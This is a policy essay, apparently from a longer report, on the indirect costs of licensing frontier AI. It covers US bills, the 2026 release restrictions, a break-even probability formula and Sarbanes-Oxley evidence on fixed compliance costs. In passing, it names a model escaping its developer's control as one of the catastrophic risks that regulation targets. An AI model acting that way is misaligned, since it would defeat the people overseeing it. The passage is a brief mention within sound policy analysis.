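# The indirect costs of licensing frontier AI: entry barriers, entrenched incumbents, delay and relocation

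## What would a frontier AI licence require, and which of its costs are indirect?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use at the time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Governments worry that a model that writes good software or helps with biology might also help somebody mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or that its developer might lose control of it. One possible response is to require a licence, an official permission that a developer must hold before it trains, deploys or releases such a system. Governments already license banks, nuclear reactors and medicines in much the same way. As of December 2026, no US federal law creates a licence for AI models, though several proposals come close and the government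 has in practice held back at least one release.

The direct costs of a licence are the ones that show up in a budget, namely fees, paperwork, tests, audits and the regulator's staff. Its indirect costs are what society loses when the licence changes who enters the industry, who competes, when products arrive and where the work happens. Both kinds weigh against the chance that the licence prevents a catastrophe, so both raise the justifying probability (written p*), the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the licence is worth having.

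### Permission, and the weaker rules around it

Under a licence, a developer has to wait for the authority's approval before it can go ahead. Milder rules let it carry on without a reply. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish its safety plans or test results, and a registration rule requires it to tell an agency who it is and what it is building. Under an audit rule, an outsider examines the company and writes a report. A damning report may bring lawsuits or lose the company customers, but the audit itself doesn't stop the developer from going ahead.

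Much of what Congress has discussed falls on the milder side of that line. For example, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Critics doubt that such rules bind anyone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and he accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeping another for its real decisions. If he is right, a rule that requires only tests and documents adds little expense for laboratories and barely changes what they do.

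Approval regulation addresses that complaint by combining mandatory tests with the regulator's power to forbid the next step based on the results. Drug approval is the familiar example.

A licence can cover the developer, the training run or the release of a model, and this choice determines which costs it brings. A developer licence works like a bank charter, in that one application covers many models and the burden falls on new entrants. A licence for a training run is decided before the developer has spent its money on computing power, but also before anybody knows what the model can do. The regulator has to judge from plans and size, which is why a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, is appealing. A release licence lets the regulator test the finished model, but by then the developer has paid for the training and would lose the whole investment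 if refused. Release is also too late to address some dangers, since a company can use a model internally for months before it sells access. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, release is the last point at which a regulator can intervene, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Who could stop a model under the current proposals

The American proposals still under consideration at the start of December 2026 differ most in who holds the veto and what happens if nobody uses it.

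| Proposal | Who could stop a model | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The model stays unreleased |
| Dario Amodei's legislative principles | The government, on the results of mandatory tests | Left open in the outline |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | The model probably goes out |
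| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model goes out |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a full licence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. According to a summary in The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, the House text covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ basic calculations (integer or floating-point operations). The head of a new department would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Afterwards, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026),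 an Associated Press report in Fortune. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison.

Two features make the bill's indirect costs hard to estimate. The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on how fast the federal government can hire staff and write rules. Developers also could not apply for permission to build "artificial superintelligence". The sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines that term to include systems that only match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. The line between systems that could be licensed and systems that could never be built would therefore matter a great deal. An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It would make testing compulsory under the Department of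 Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

Anthropic's draft bill is near the opposite end. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a bill that would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger of a listed kind. The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington,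 D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

Anthropic's draft is not strictly a licence, since the developer never needs permission. An approval regime delays every covered model, and developers bear the losses if the regulator is slow. The draft delays only models that are challenged, which leaves the public at risk if the court is slow or unconvinced. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, favours a clear-cut trigger and a judge because officials with wide discretion could punish companies they dislike, but it concedes that such protections would slow the response to a real emergency. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories caused harm on the scale set out in the draft. The government would therefore have to win its case on a forecast, without a precedent.

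The Senate negotiators' draft would give Washington more power, according to Reuters reporting summarised in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company that wanted to challenge the block would have to sue in federal court. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports a related idea, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps.

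On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his company's draft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a rule that ties the pace of frontier development to progress on safety. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block models that failed independent tests, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more advanced one. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom, in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), adds that under the fifth principle the government could stop training or deployment when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up. This is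 approval regulation, though Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wants a federal bill to be mainly a floor that states may build on, whereas the company's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The two superintelligence bills are in committee. Anthropic's text is a private draft that members of Congress have seen, and Amodei calls his own principles an early outline. The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, when Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers. Senator Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee and one of the negotiators, hopes for common ground on catastrophic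 risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January has to start again, and would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote to override him. Lau and colleagues report Democratic majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of two thirds.

### The restrictions of June and July 2026

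While Congress debated, the executive branch controlled releases without a statute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in response. Under the order's third section, as Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, national security agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and then set up a framework for developers. Through it, a developer may ask whether its unreleased model is covered, give the government up to thirty days of access before release, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The same section rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

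On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and directed the company to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic could not reliably do that, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government later let it offer Mythos again to a small group of approved cyber defenders. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only to a few partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day but restricted it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

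GPT-5.6 reached the general public at least twelve days late. It is less certain how long the Anthropic models were unavailable, because Reddy and the fullest chronology, the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), date the withdrawal but not Fable 5's return. Anthropic's customers lost access to models they were already using, whereas OpenAI's had to wait for a new one.

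The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of this administration, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Officials set the standard, decided who got early access and chose the release date. Anthropic's treatment also showed every other developer what might happen if they refused. Reddy adds that developers have two incentives to take part. The benchmark is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, and the government helps choose the early partners, so taking part is commercially valuable.

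The government's case rests on the text of the order, which makes the framework voluntary and explicitly disclaims licensing. On that reading, the export controls were a separate security measure about foreign access, and OpenAI agreed to a request it was free to decline. Even the Center for American Progress grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Outsiders cannot check whether the framework is in fact voluntary, because the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it.

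Under the strict definition, the United States did not license frontier AI in the summer of 2026, because the law did not require OpenAI to have permission. But the arrangement affected the timing of GPT-5.6 as a licence would have. Two companies over four weeks are weak evidence of a standing system. A developer launching a highly capable model without asking would be a better test. If the Commerce Department took no action against the developer, it would be fair to call the arrangement voluntary.

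### Losses, transfers and the right comparison

The twelve days belong to one of five indirect costs that a licence can impose:

- Lost entry: companies that never start, or that stay small to avoid the rule, and the products they would have made.
- Entrenchment: the protection that a rule gives to established firms against new rivals, which lets them charge more or improve more slowly.
- Regulatory capture: a regulator that comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, so that the rules cost more and protect less.
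- Delay: useful systems that arrive late.
- Relocation: research, staff and companies that move to places the rule does not reach.

These indirect costs overlap. A start-up that never opens is lost entry, and its absence also helps entrench incumbents, so simply adding the two together would count some of the harm twice.

A larger error is to treat every private loss as a loss to society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies sell 100 million units of AI service a month at $10 each, which is also what a unit costs to supply. A licence requirement keeps a rival out, the remaining firm raises its price to $12, and customers buy only 90 million units. They pay $180 million more for those units than before, but this is a transfer because the firm gains the same amount. Society loses the benefit of the 10 million units no longer sold. Customers valued those units at between $10 and $12,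 an average of $1 more than they cost to supply, so the loss is $10 million. Customers therefore lose $190 million a month in total, of which $10 million is a loss to society.

The transfer may still matter, for fairness or because it concentrates power, but it should not be counted as a loss. It can become one if the protected firm spends part of its $180 million on lobbying to keep the rival out, because the lawyers and consultants it hires could have done something useful instead.

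The result is very different if the excluded rival had a better product. If its service would have been worth $3 more per unit to the same buyers, at the same cost, society loses $300 million a month on the original 100 million units, and no one gains any of it. Most of the argument about licensing and innovation depends on whether the excluded firms would have offered better products, which is hard to observe because those firms are not in the market.

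Relocation is also partly a transfer and partly a loss. If a laboratory moves from California to another country, the United States loses jobs and tax revenue that the other country gains. The world as a whole loses only the resources wasted in the move and any safety the licence was meant to provide but no longer does.

Each of these costs has to be measured against what would have happened without the licence. The loss from delay is therefore smaller than the full value of the late product. If a new model is worth *v* a day to its users and the best one already available is worth *u*, a delay of *d* days loses users about *d*(*v* − *u*), less whatever the early partners gained in the meantime. For GPT-5.6, *d* was about twelve, and Altman's statement is a public record of the launch the company says it had planned, which analysts rarely have. OpenAI had some reason to blame the government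 for a restricted launch, but the later clearance is consistent with its account.

Companies also delay their own work voluntarily. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones. If that wait became its normal practice, the statutory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay Anthropic by only 46 to 76 additional days, but would delay a competitor with no waiting period by the full 60 to 90. Voluntary restraint is an unreliable baseline, however. Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its commitments is enough to endanger the public. If restraint would have broken down without a law, the licence would cause more delay and prevent more harm than today's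 practice suggests.

Likewise, a licence does not keep out a newcomer that could never have raised the money for a frontier training run. Without a statutory licence, developers may still face government intervention. In the summer of 2026, that intervention was an export-control order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users, and later a voluntary framework that the administration declined to publish. A licence with published criteria and a right of appeal might cause less delay and uncertainty than these measures, in which case part of its indirect cost would be negative.

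## How do indirect costs raise the probability that justifies a licence?

Weighing a licence's costs against the harm it prevents takes five quantities, all measured over the same period:

- *p*, the probability of a catastrophe if there is no licence
- *L*, the loss in money if the catastrophe happens
- *e*, the licence's efficacy, which is the share of *p* that it removes
- *D*, the direct cost
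- *I*, the indirect cost, with transfers left out

Without the licence, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the probability falls to *p* × (1 − *e*), so the licence prevents an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It pays when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *D* + *I*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the justifying probability:

p* = (*D* + *I*) / (*e* × *L*)

An analyst who counted only direct costs would get *D* / (*e* × *L*). The full threshold is 1 + *I*/*D* times as high.

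In an example with made-up numbers, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the licence removes 10% of its probability, and direct costs are $1 billion a year. Then p* is $1 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.01% a year. Indirect costs of $99 billion a year would bring the total to $100 billion and raise p* a hundredfold, to 1%. If the licence then lost half its efficacy because developers moved out of its reach, p* would double to 2%. Someone who puts the annual risk at 0.1% would support the licence on the first calculation and oppose it on the other two.

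p* can be compared directly only with a forecast that covers the same period. The costs here are annual, so p* is an annual probability, and a 1% chance each year amounts to nearly a 10% chance over a decade.

The multiplier can also mislead, because it shows how far a paperwork-only estimate understates the total cost, but the decision depends on the total itself. The multiplier is 100 in this example because *D* is so small. A licence with the same indirect costs but direct costs of $100 billion would have a multiplier of only about two, yet it would be harder to justify.

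### Where each indirect cost enters

Lost entry, delay and the social loss from higher prices all raise *I*. Their effect is additive, so in the example each extra $100 billion a year raises p* by one percentage point.

Leakage, the share of restricted activity that moves to places or actors the rule does not reach, lowers *e* instead. Suppose the licence would remove 10% of the risk if everybody stayed, but developers who account for half of the risk go abroad. If their work is exactly as dangerous there, the licence still removes 10% of the other half, and *e* is 5%. If their work becomes more dangerous after the move, perhaps because the new host inspects less, *e* falls further. With *e*₀ for the efficacy without leakage, λ for the share of the risk that moves and *g* for the proportional increase in its danger,

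*e* = *e*₀ × (1 − λ) − λ × *g*

| Invented case | Total cost a year | *e* | p* a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost only | $1 billion | 10% | 0.01% |
| Indirect costs added | $100 billion | 10% | 1% |
| Half the risk moves, equally dangerous | $100 billion | 5% | 2% |
| Half the risk moves and becomes 5% more dangerous | $100 billion | 2.5% | 4% |
| Half the risk moves and becomes 10% more dangerous | $100 billion | 0% | None is high enough |

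In the last row, the extra danger abroad cancels everything the licence achieves at home, so the licence costs $100 billion a year without reducing the overall danger. The case for a licence with a modest *e*₀ is much more sensitive to *g* than to another few billion dollars of cost.

If an analyst includes American jobs that relocate to Canada in *I*, then *L* should include only the American share of the damage. If that share were a quarter, p* would be four times as high.

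Regulatory capture affects both *e* and *I*. A regulator that favours the established firms may test them leniently, which lowers *e*, and impose extra requirements on newcomers, which raises *I*. If efficacy halves while the total cost doubles, p* quadruples.

Concentration is harder to account for, because it may create dangers of its own. If most people depend on one or two developers, a single flaw could affect nearly all of them at once, or a company could grow powerful enough to defy its government. If the licence adds a probability *q* of a separate loss *M*, the expected loss *q* × *M* is added to the costs in the numerator. In the example, an extra 0.1% annual chance of a $100 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, which would raise p* from 1% to 2%. But concentration could also help. Fewer developers would be easier to inspect and might race each other less,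 which would raise *e*. I don't think it's obvious from theory alone whether concentration raises or lowers p*.

### Counting delay once on each side

Delay causes the most confusion because it can be both a cost and the way a licence reduces risk. A waiting period keeps a useful model from its users, but it also gives testers time to find flaws and companies time to patch software the model could attack. Both effects belong in the formula, and an analyst who changes one has to change the other.

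Suppose that of the 10 percentage points of efficacy in the example, 6 come from the tests and 4 from the extra time. A reformer proposes a fast track that removes the waiting and cuts the total cost from $100 billion to $50 billion. If the reformer leaves *e* at 10%, p* appears to fall to 0.5%. But removing the wait also lowers *e* to 6%, so p* is about 0.83%. Opponents of the licence can make the reverse mistake by counting the full $100 billion cost but only the 6 points from the tests, which gives 1.67% instead of 1%. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help build the next one is an extreme case, since nearly all of its benefit would come from the delay.

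Measuring risk over a fixed period can also make a delay look like prevention. If a system carries the same small risk every month after its release, a licence that delays the release by six months cuts the exposure in a ten-year analysis from 120 months to 114. The licence then seems to have an efficacy of 5% even if the system is no safer, because the analysis leaves out a catastrophe that happens in the eleventh year. Six more months without that risk are worth something, but the lasting reduction in risk depends on what people do with them.

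### Where the method comes from

Economists call this break-even analysis, and they use it when they can estimate a rule's costs but not its benefits. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) explains it with an example adapted from Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama.

The main official guidance in the United States is Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB recommends a break-even calculation when important benefits or costs are hard to measure. OMB finalised a revision in November 2023 but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and the White House still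 required such analysis in November 2026. However, the administration has also formally told agencies to ignore it in certain circumstances. Shapiro (2025), in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, thinks this may end the era in which presidents at least tried to respect the norm. The circular does not bind Congress, which could therefore pass a licensing statute without anybody having estimated *I*.

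Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied cost-benefit reasoning to much larger disasters in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One*, a critical review by Parson (2007), describes the book's coverage of asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. In a talk reported by the libertarian magazine Reason, Posner worked backwards from spending to probability. He put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and noted that the government was spending $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. That spending implied an annual probability of 1 in 500,000, and he thought the real figure was much higher. The arithmetic assumes that the research removes the whole risk. If it removed a tenth, the implied probability would be 1 in 50,000, which weakens his case that the government was spending too little.

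Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated how many attacks would justify the $75 billion a year that American governments added to security spending after 11 September 2001. They assumed the money cut the risk by 45%. If each attack did $100 million of damage, the spending would have to protect against 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year. For a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York, which might cost $5 trillion, one attack every 30 years would be enough.

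They also estimated indirect costs of $417 billion from 2001 to 2011, against $690 billion of direct spending. These included $100 billion for airport delays, $32 billion for road deaths among people who drove to avoid the delays, and $245 billion in deadweight and consumer losses. Mueller and Stewart left indirect costs out of their headline calculation to favour the spending they were criticising. Including their 2009 figures for private spending and indirect costs raises the annual total from $75 billion to $132 billion. The required number of $100 million attacks then rises to about 2,930, and the nuclear bomb would have to go off every 17 years. The indirect costs were large, but far less than 99 times the direct ones.

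They assumed that older measures and a more alert public had already removed 50% of the original risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points, or 90% of what was left. Either the 45% or the 90% works if *p* uses the same baseline, but applying the 90% to the original risk would make the benefit look twice as large as it is. For AI, if *p* is the probability after companies' voluntary testing, then *e* should include only what the licence adds to that testing.

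### What if nobody knows any of the numbers?

The Precautionary Principle avoids the calculation because, as Sunstein describes it, it calls for regulation even before anyone has established that the danger is serious. Sunstein has long objected that regulation creates risks too, so a strict version of the principle would forbid the licence as well as what it licenses. For example, a licence that holds back a medical system may lead to deaths.

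Posner himself seems to have doubted such calculations. In an online chat in 2005, a reader told him that cars were statistically more dangerous than terrorists, and Posner asked how the reader could know that. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) accused him of abandoning his own method because the probabilities were uncertain.

This objection is stronger for frontier AI than for terrorism. Mueller and Stewart could use decades of attack records and check their estimates against insurance prices. In 2009 the median terrorism premium for a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies an annual chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Suppose the licence costs $100 billion a year, *L* is between $10 trillion and $1 quadrillion, and *e* is between 1% and 30%. Then p* could be anything from 0.03% to 100%. Much of the range in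 *L* depends on how one values lost lives and future generations.

The threshold is still useful for finding out which disagreement matters. Take two people who put the annual probability of catastrophe at 5% and 0.5%, and go back to the invented example:

- If only direct costs counted, p* would be 0.01%. Both would support the licence, so they would have no need to settle their disagreement about *p*.
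- With the indirect costs, p* is 1%. They disagree about the licence because they disagree about *p*, so better forecasts might help.
- If the licence removed only 1% of the risk, p* would be 10% and both would oppose it. To change their minds, its supporters would need evidence that it works, and a somewhat more alarming forecast would do little.

One can also solve for the risk reduction or the cost at which a licence is justified. At a cost of $100 billion a year, the person who puts the chance of disaster at 5% should support any licence that removes more than 2% of the risk. The person who puts it at 0.5% should support a licence that removes 10% of the risk, provided it costs less than $50 billion a year. People can argue about how much risk a licence removes and what it costs without first agreeing on the chance of disaster.

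Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use the method in this way and say that it "does not of itself make the decision". They calculate that the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget pays for itself if it cuts risk by 90% and an attack on the scale of 11 September would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Some readers will find that frequency plausible and others will regard 2001 as an aberration, but both can see that they disagree about how often such attacks would happen.

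The formula treats a certain loss of $100 billion as equal to a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion. A risk-averse society would pay more than $100 billion to avoid that gamble, which lowers p*. But a licence that clears the threshold may still not be justified, because society faces many possible catastrophes and each programme to avert one leaves people with less money for the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down in this case, since it can be wrong to avert every catastrophe even when averting each one would be worthwhile on its own. At $100 billion a year this is a minor correction for an economy the size of America's, but it would matter if the licence slowed growth across the whole economy.

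## Do fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms?

A licence can keep firms out even if the regulator never rejects an application, because some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they do not grow in proportion to a firm's size. A start-up needs a lawyer to read the rule just as a large company does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs every firm in an industry $1 million a year. A firm with $500 million of revenue loses 0.2% of it, while a firm with $20 million loses 5%. The rule also raises the smallest size at which entry pays. If *F* is a firm's ordinary fixed costs, *C* its fixed compliance cost and *m* the share of each dollar it keeps after the costs that rise with sales, the firm breaks even at a revenue of

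*R* = (*F* + *C*) / *m*

With *F* at $4 million and *m* at 20%, a start-up breaks even at $20 million of revenue without the rule and $25 million with it. Founders who expect $22 million of revenue would make $400,000 a year without the rule, but stay out with it. If *m* were only 10%, the rule would raise the break-even point by $10 million instead of $5 million, so the same compliance cost is a higher barrier in a business with thin margins.

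### Section 404 and the $75 million line

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess every year the internal controls that their company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to test those controls and report on the managers' assessment.

The obligations depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of $75 million or more had to comply from late 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the rules for smaller companies. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's report, but not from the managers' report.

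Small companies pay more for audits relative to their size. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, against 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion, according to Fox News. But that gap doesn't measure the effect of section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because big companies already paid less relative to their size. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) estimates that before the act, a company with ten times the float paid only about 2.6 times as much for its audit.

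To isolate the rule's effect, researchers compare companies with floats just above and just below $75 million. These companies are much alike except for their obligations, so a sudden jump in audit fees at the threshold is probably due to the rule. This method is called regression discontinuity. Suppose typical fees are $150,000 just below the threshold and $290,000 just above it. The small difference in float could explain only a small part of the $140,000 gap. If 10% of companies below the threshold comply anyway and only 80% of those above it do, crossing the threshold changes the behaviour of 70% of companies. Researchers would then divide $140,000 by 0.7, which gives $200,000 for each company that complies because of the rule. Adjusting for partial compliance in this way is called "fuzzy" regression discontinuity.

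Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million threshold for American companies and a similar one at $700 million, below which foreign companies could delay the auditor's report. He found that section 404 led companies to report earnings more conservatively and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. According to Ewens and colleagues, he estimated a 98% increase in audit fees. They apply this to the median earlier fee of companies near the threshold and get about $132,000 a year.

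If investors expected a company with a $95 million float to pay that extra $132,000 a year forever, and discounted it at 7% a year, its shares would lose about $1.9 million in value, or 2% of the float. Audit fees alone could therefore cause a noticeable fall in value, even without counting managers' time. The fall means that shareholders in these companies expected to pay more than they gained, but it doesn't include any benefit to investors elsewhere.

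The estimates apply to companies near the $75 million threshold, so they are less informative about very small or very large ones. The comparison also assumes that companies cannot choose which side of the threshold they are on, but many can.

### What companies did to stay small

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied companies that could avoid section 404 between 2003 and 2008 by staying below the size threshold. They found that some did so deliberately, and that these companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders and published more bad news. The companies that stayed below the threshold were presumably those with the most to lose from complying, which would bias a simple comparison with companies just above it.

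Ewens and colleagues used this avoidance to measure the cost of the rule, a method known as bunching estimation. Suppose there would normally be 10 companies in every $1 million band of float above $75 million, and that after the rule takes effect there are 200 more companies than usual just below $75 million. Those 200 must have come from the 20 bands above that, so the company that shrank the most would otherwise have had a float of about $95 million. For that company, avoiding the rule cost almost exactly as much as obeying it, so a researcher who can estimate the cost of avoidance can also estimate the cost of the rule.

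Companies cannot control their share price precisely, so the surplus is spread out below the threshold. Ewens and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of floats in 2003–2007 with that in 1994–2002. They estimated that the marginal company would otherwise have had a float of $94.5 million. It got below the threshold by replacing shares with debt, which raised its leverage by 10.8 percentage points. Using previous research on the cost of excess debt, they estimated that the rule, together with earlier filing deadlines that began at the same threshold, cost the company $122,000 a year.

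That figure is net of any benefit to the company itself, such as cheaper capital, and it includes costs that never appear in the accounts. It is much lower than the costs companies report. In surveys, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median cost of $510,000 a year for section 404, though companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to exaggerate.

To extend the estimate to other companies, Ewens and colleagues used the same surveys to see how costs change with size. A company with ten times the float spends about 2.9 times as much on section 404. Applied to the $122,000, this gives:

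| Public float | Cost a year | Share of float |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $44,000 | 0.44% |
| $94.5 million | $122,000 | 0.13% |
| $1 billion | $360,000 | 0.04% |
| $10 billion | $1 million | 0.01% |

The companies in the top and bottom rows differ greatly in size from those that Ewens and colleagues could observe, and most companies with a $10 million float never had to hire an auditor for this purpose. Still, the cost clearly rises less than proportionally with size, so the burden relative to size is far heavier on the smallest companies.

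The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), also covers two other sets of disclosure and governance rules, with thresholds at $25 million and $700 million. Each of the three sets costs companies near its threshold between 1.2% and 1.8% of their market value. For the median public company the total is 4.3%, ranging from 2.1% to 6.3% depending on the extrapolation.

These estimates depend on how companies avoided the rule. Gao and colleagues and Ewens and colleagues both found that companies paid out more cash and released more bad news, but Ewens and colleagues found no clear change in investment or in insiders' shareholdings. If companies did cut investment, as Gao and colleagues found, avoiding the rule cost them more than the extra debt suggests, so the rule must have cost more too. Society would also have lost more, because cancelling a project is usually more wasteful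 than swapping shares for debt.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* finds a modest surplus of companies below $75 million, concentrated in 2003–2009 and almost absent in 2010–2015. Ewens and colleagues used 2003–2007 for this threshold, so their estimate covers the years when companies were trying hardest to avoid the rule. One likely reason for the change is that the audit regulator adopted a lighter standard for these reports in 2007. The surplus could also have vanished because companies found it harder to hold their float down, in which case the rule may have stayed just as expensive.

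GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the most recent official evidence, examined a random sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption in 2020–2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. This is a much smaller percentage than Iliev's 98%, but it doesn't prove that the rule has become cheap, because the newer companies were larger. Since 2020 the SEC has also exempted companies with less than $100 million of revenue and a float below $700 million, so fewer small companies lose their exemption. In dollars the newer increase is larger, although it isn't adjusted for inflation, and GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

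One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Among larger companies, a survey by the consultancy Protiviti found that those with more than $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million on internal compliance, while those with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million.

### Did the costs keep companies off the stock market?

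The number of companies on American stock exchanges fell from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000, according to Columbia Business School, and many business groups blame regulation. Ewens and colleagues tested that explanation on 21,066 venture-backed start-ups. They estimated how much the expected cost of regulation reduced each start-up's chance of an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and then recalculated that chance without the cost.

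According to a 2022 draft paper, removing Sarbanes-Oxley would have raised the average chance of an IPO after 2000 from 0.95% to 0.96% a year. Many candidates were small enough to be exempt, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a rule without an exemption. Removing all the costs measured in the paper would have raised the chance to 1.4%, so those costs explain 7.4% of the fall in IPOs since the 1990s (7.3% in the published version).

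Both sides of the debate could use that last result. An increase in the chance of an IPO from 0.95% to 1.4% means nearly 50% more IPOs, a large effect for any single policy. But for the percentages to fit, the chance before 2000 must have been about 7%, so something else caused most of the decline. Ewens thinks the main reason is that companies can now raise large sums privately.

Companies that had already listed reacted less. Researchers at the RAND Corporation argued in 2006 that the higher costs had prompted more small companies to go private, as Fox News reported, but Ewens and colleagues found no significant effect of regulatory costs on such decisions. They attribute this to much of the expense coming at the start. A public company that has already built its control system cannot recover the money by going private, whereas a private company can still avoid the expense by not listing.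 If a licence works the same way, counting the firms that leave will miss most of its effect, because the firms it deters never enter.

A 2014 study that GAO reviewed found that the costs of going public and maintaining a Sarbanes-Oxley compliance system led some smaller companies to sell themselves to a public company instead of listing their own shares. The buyer might well keep the product going, so this is a smaller loss than if the company had never started, but it leaves one fewer independent rival.

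A company can stay private and still sell its products, but a developer without a required licence could not legally do the work the licence covers. A licence that costs as much as a stock-market listing could therefore deter more entry than the stock-market figures suggest.

### What investors got in return

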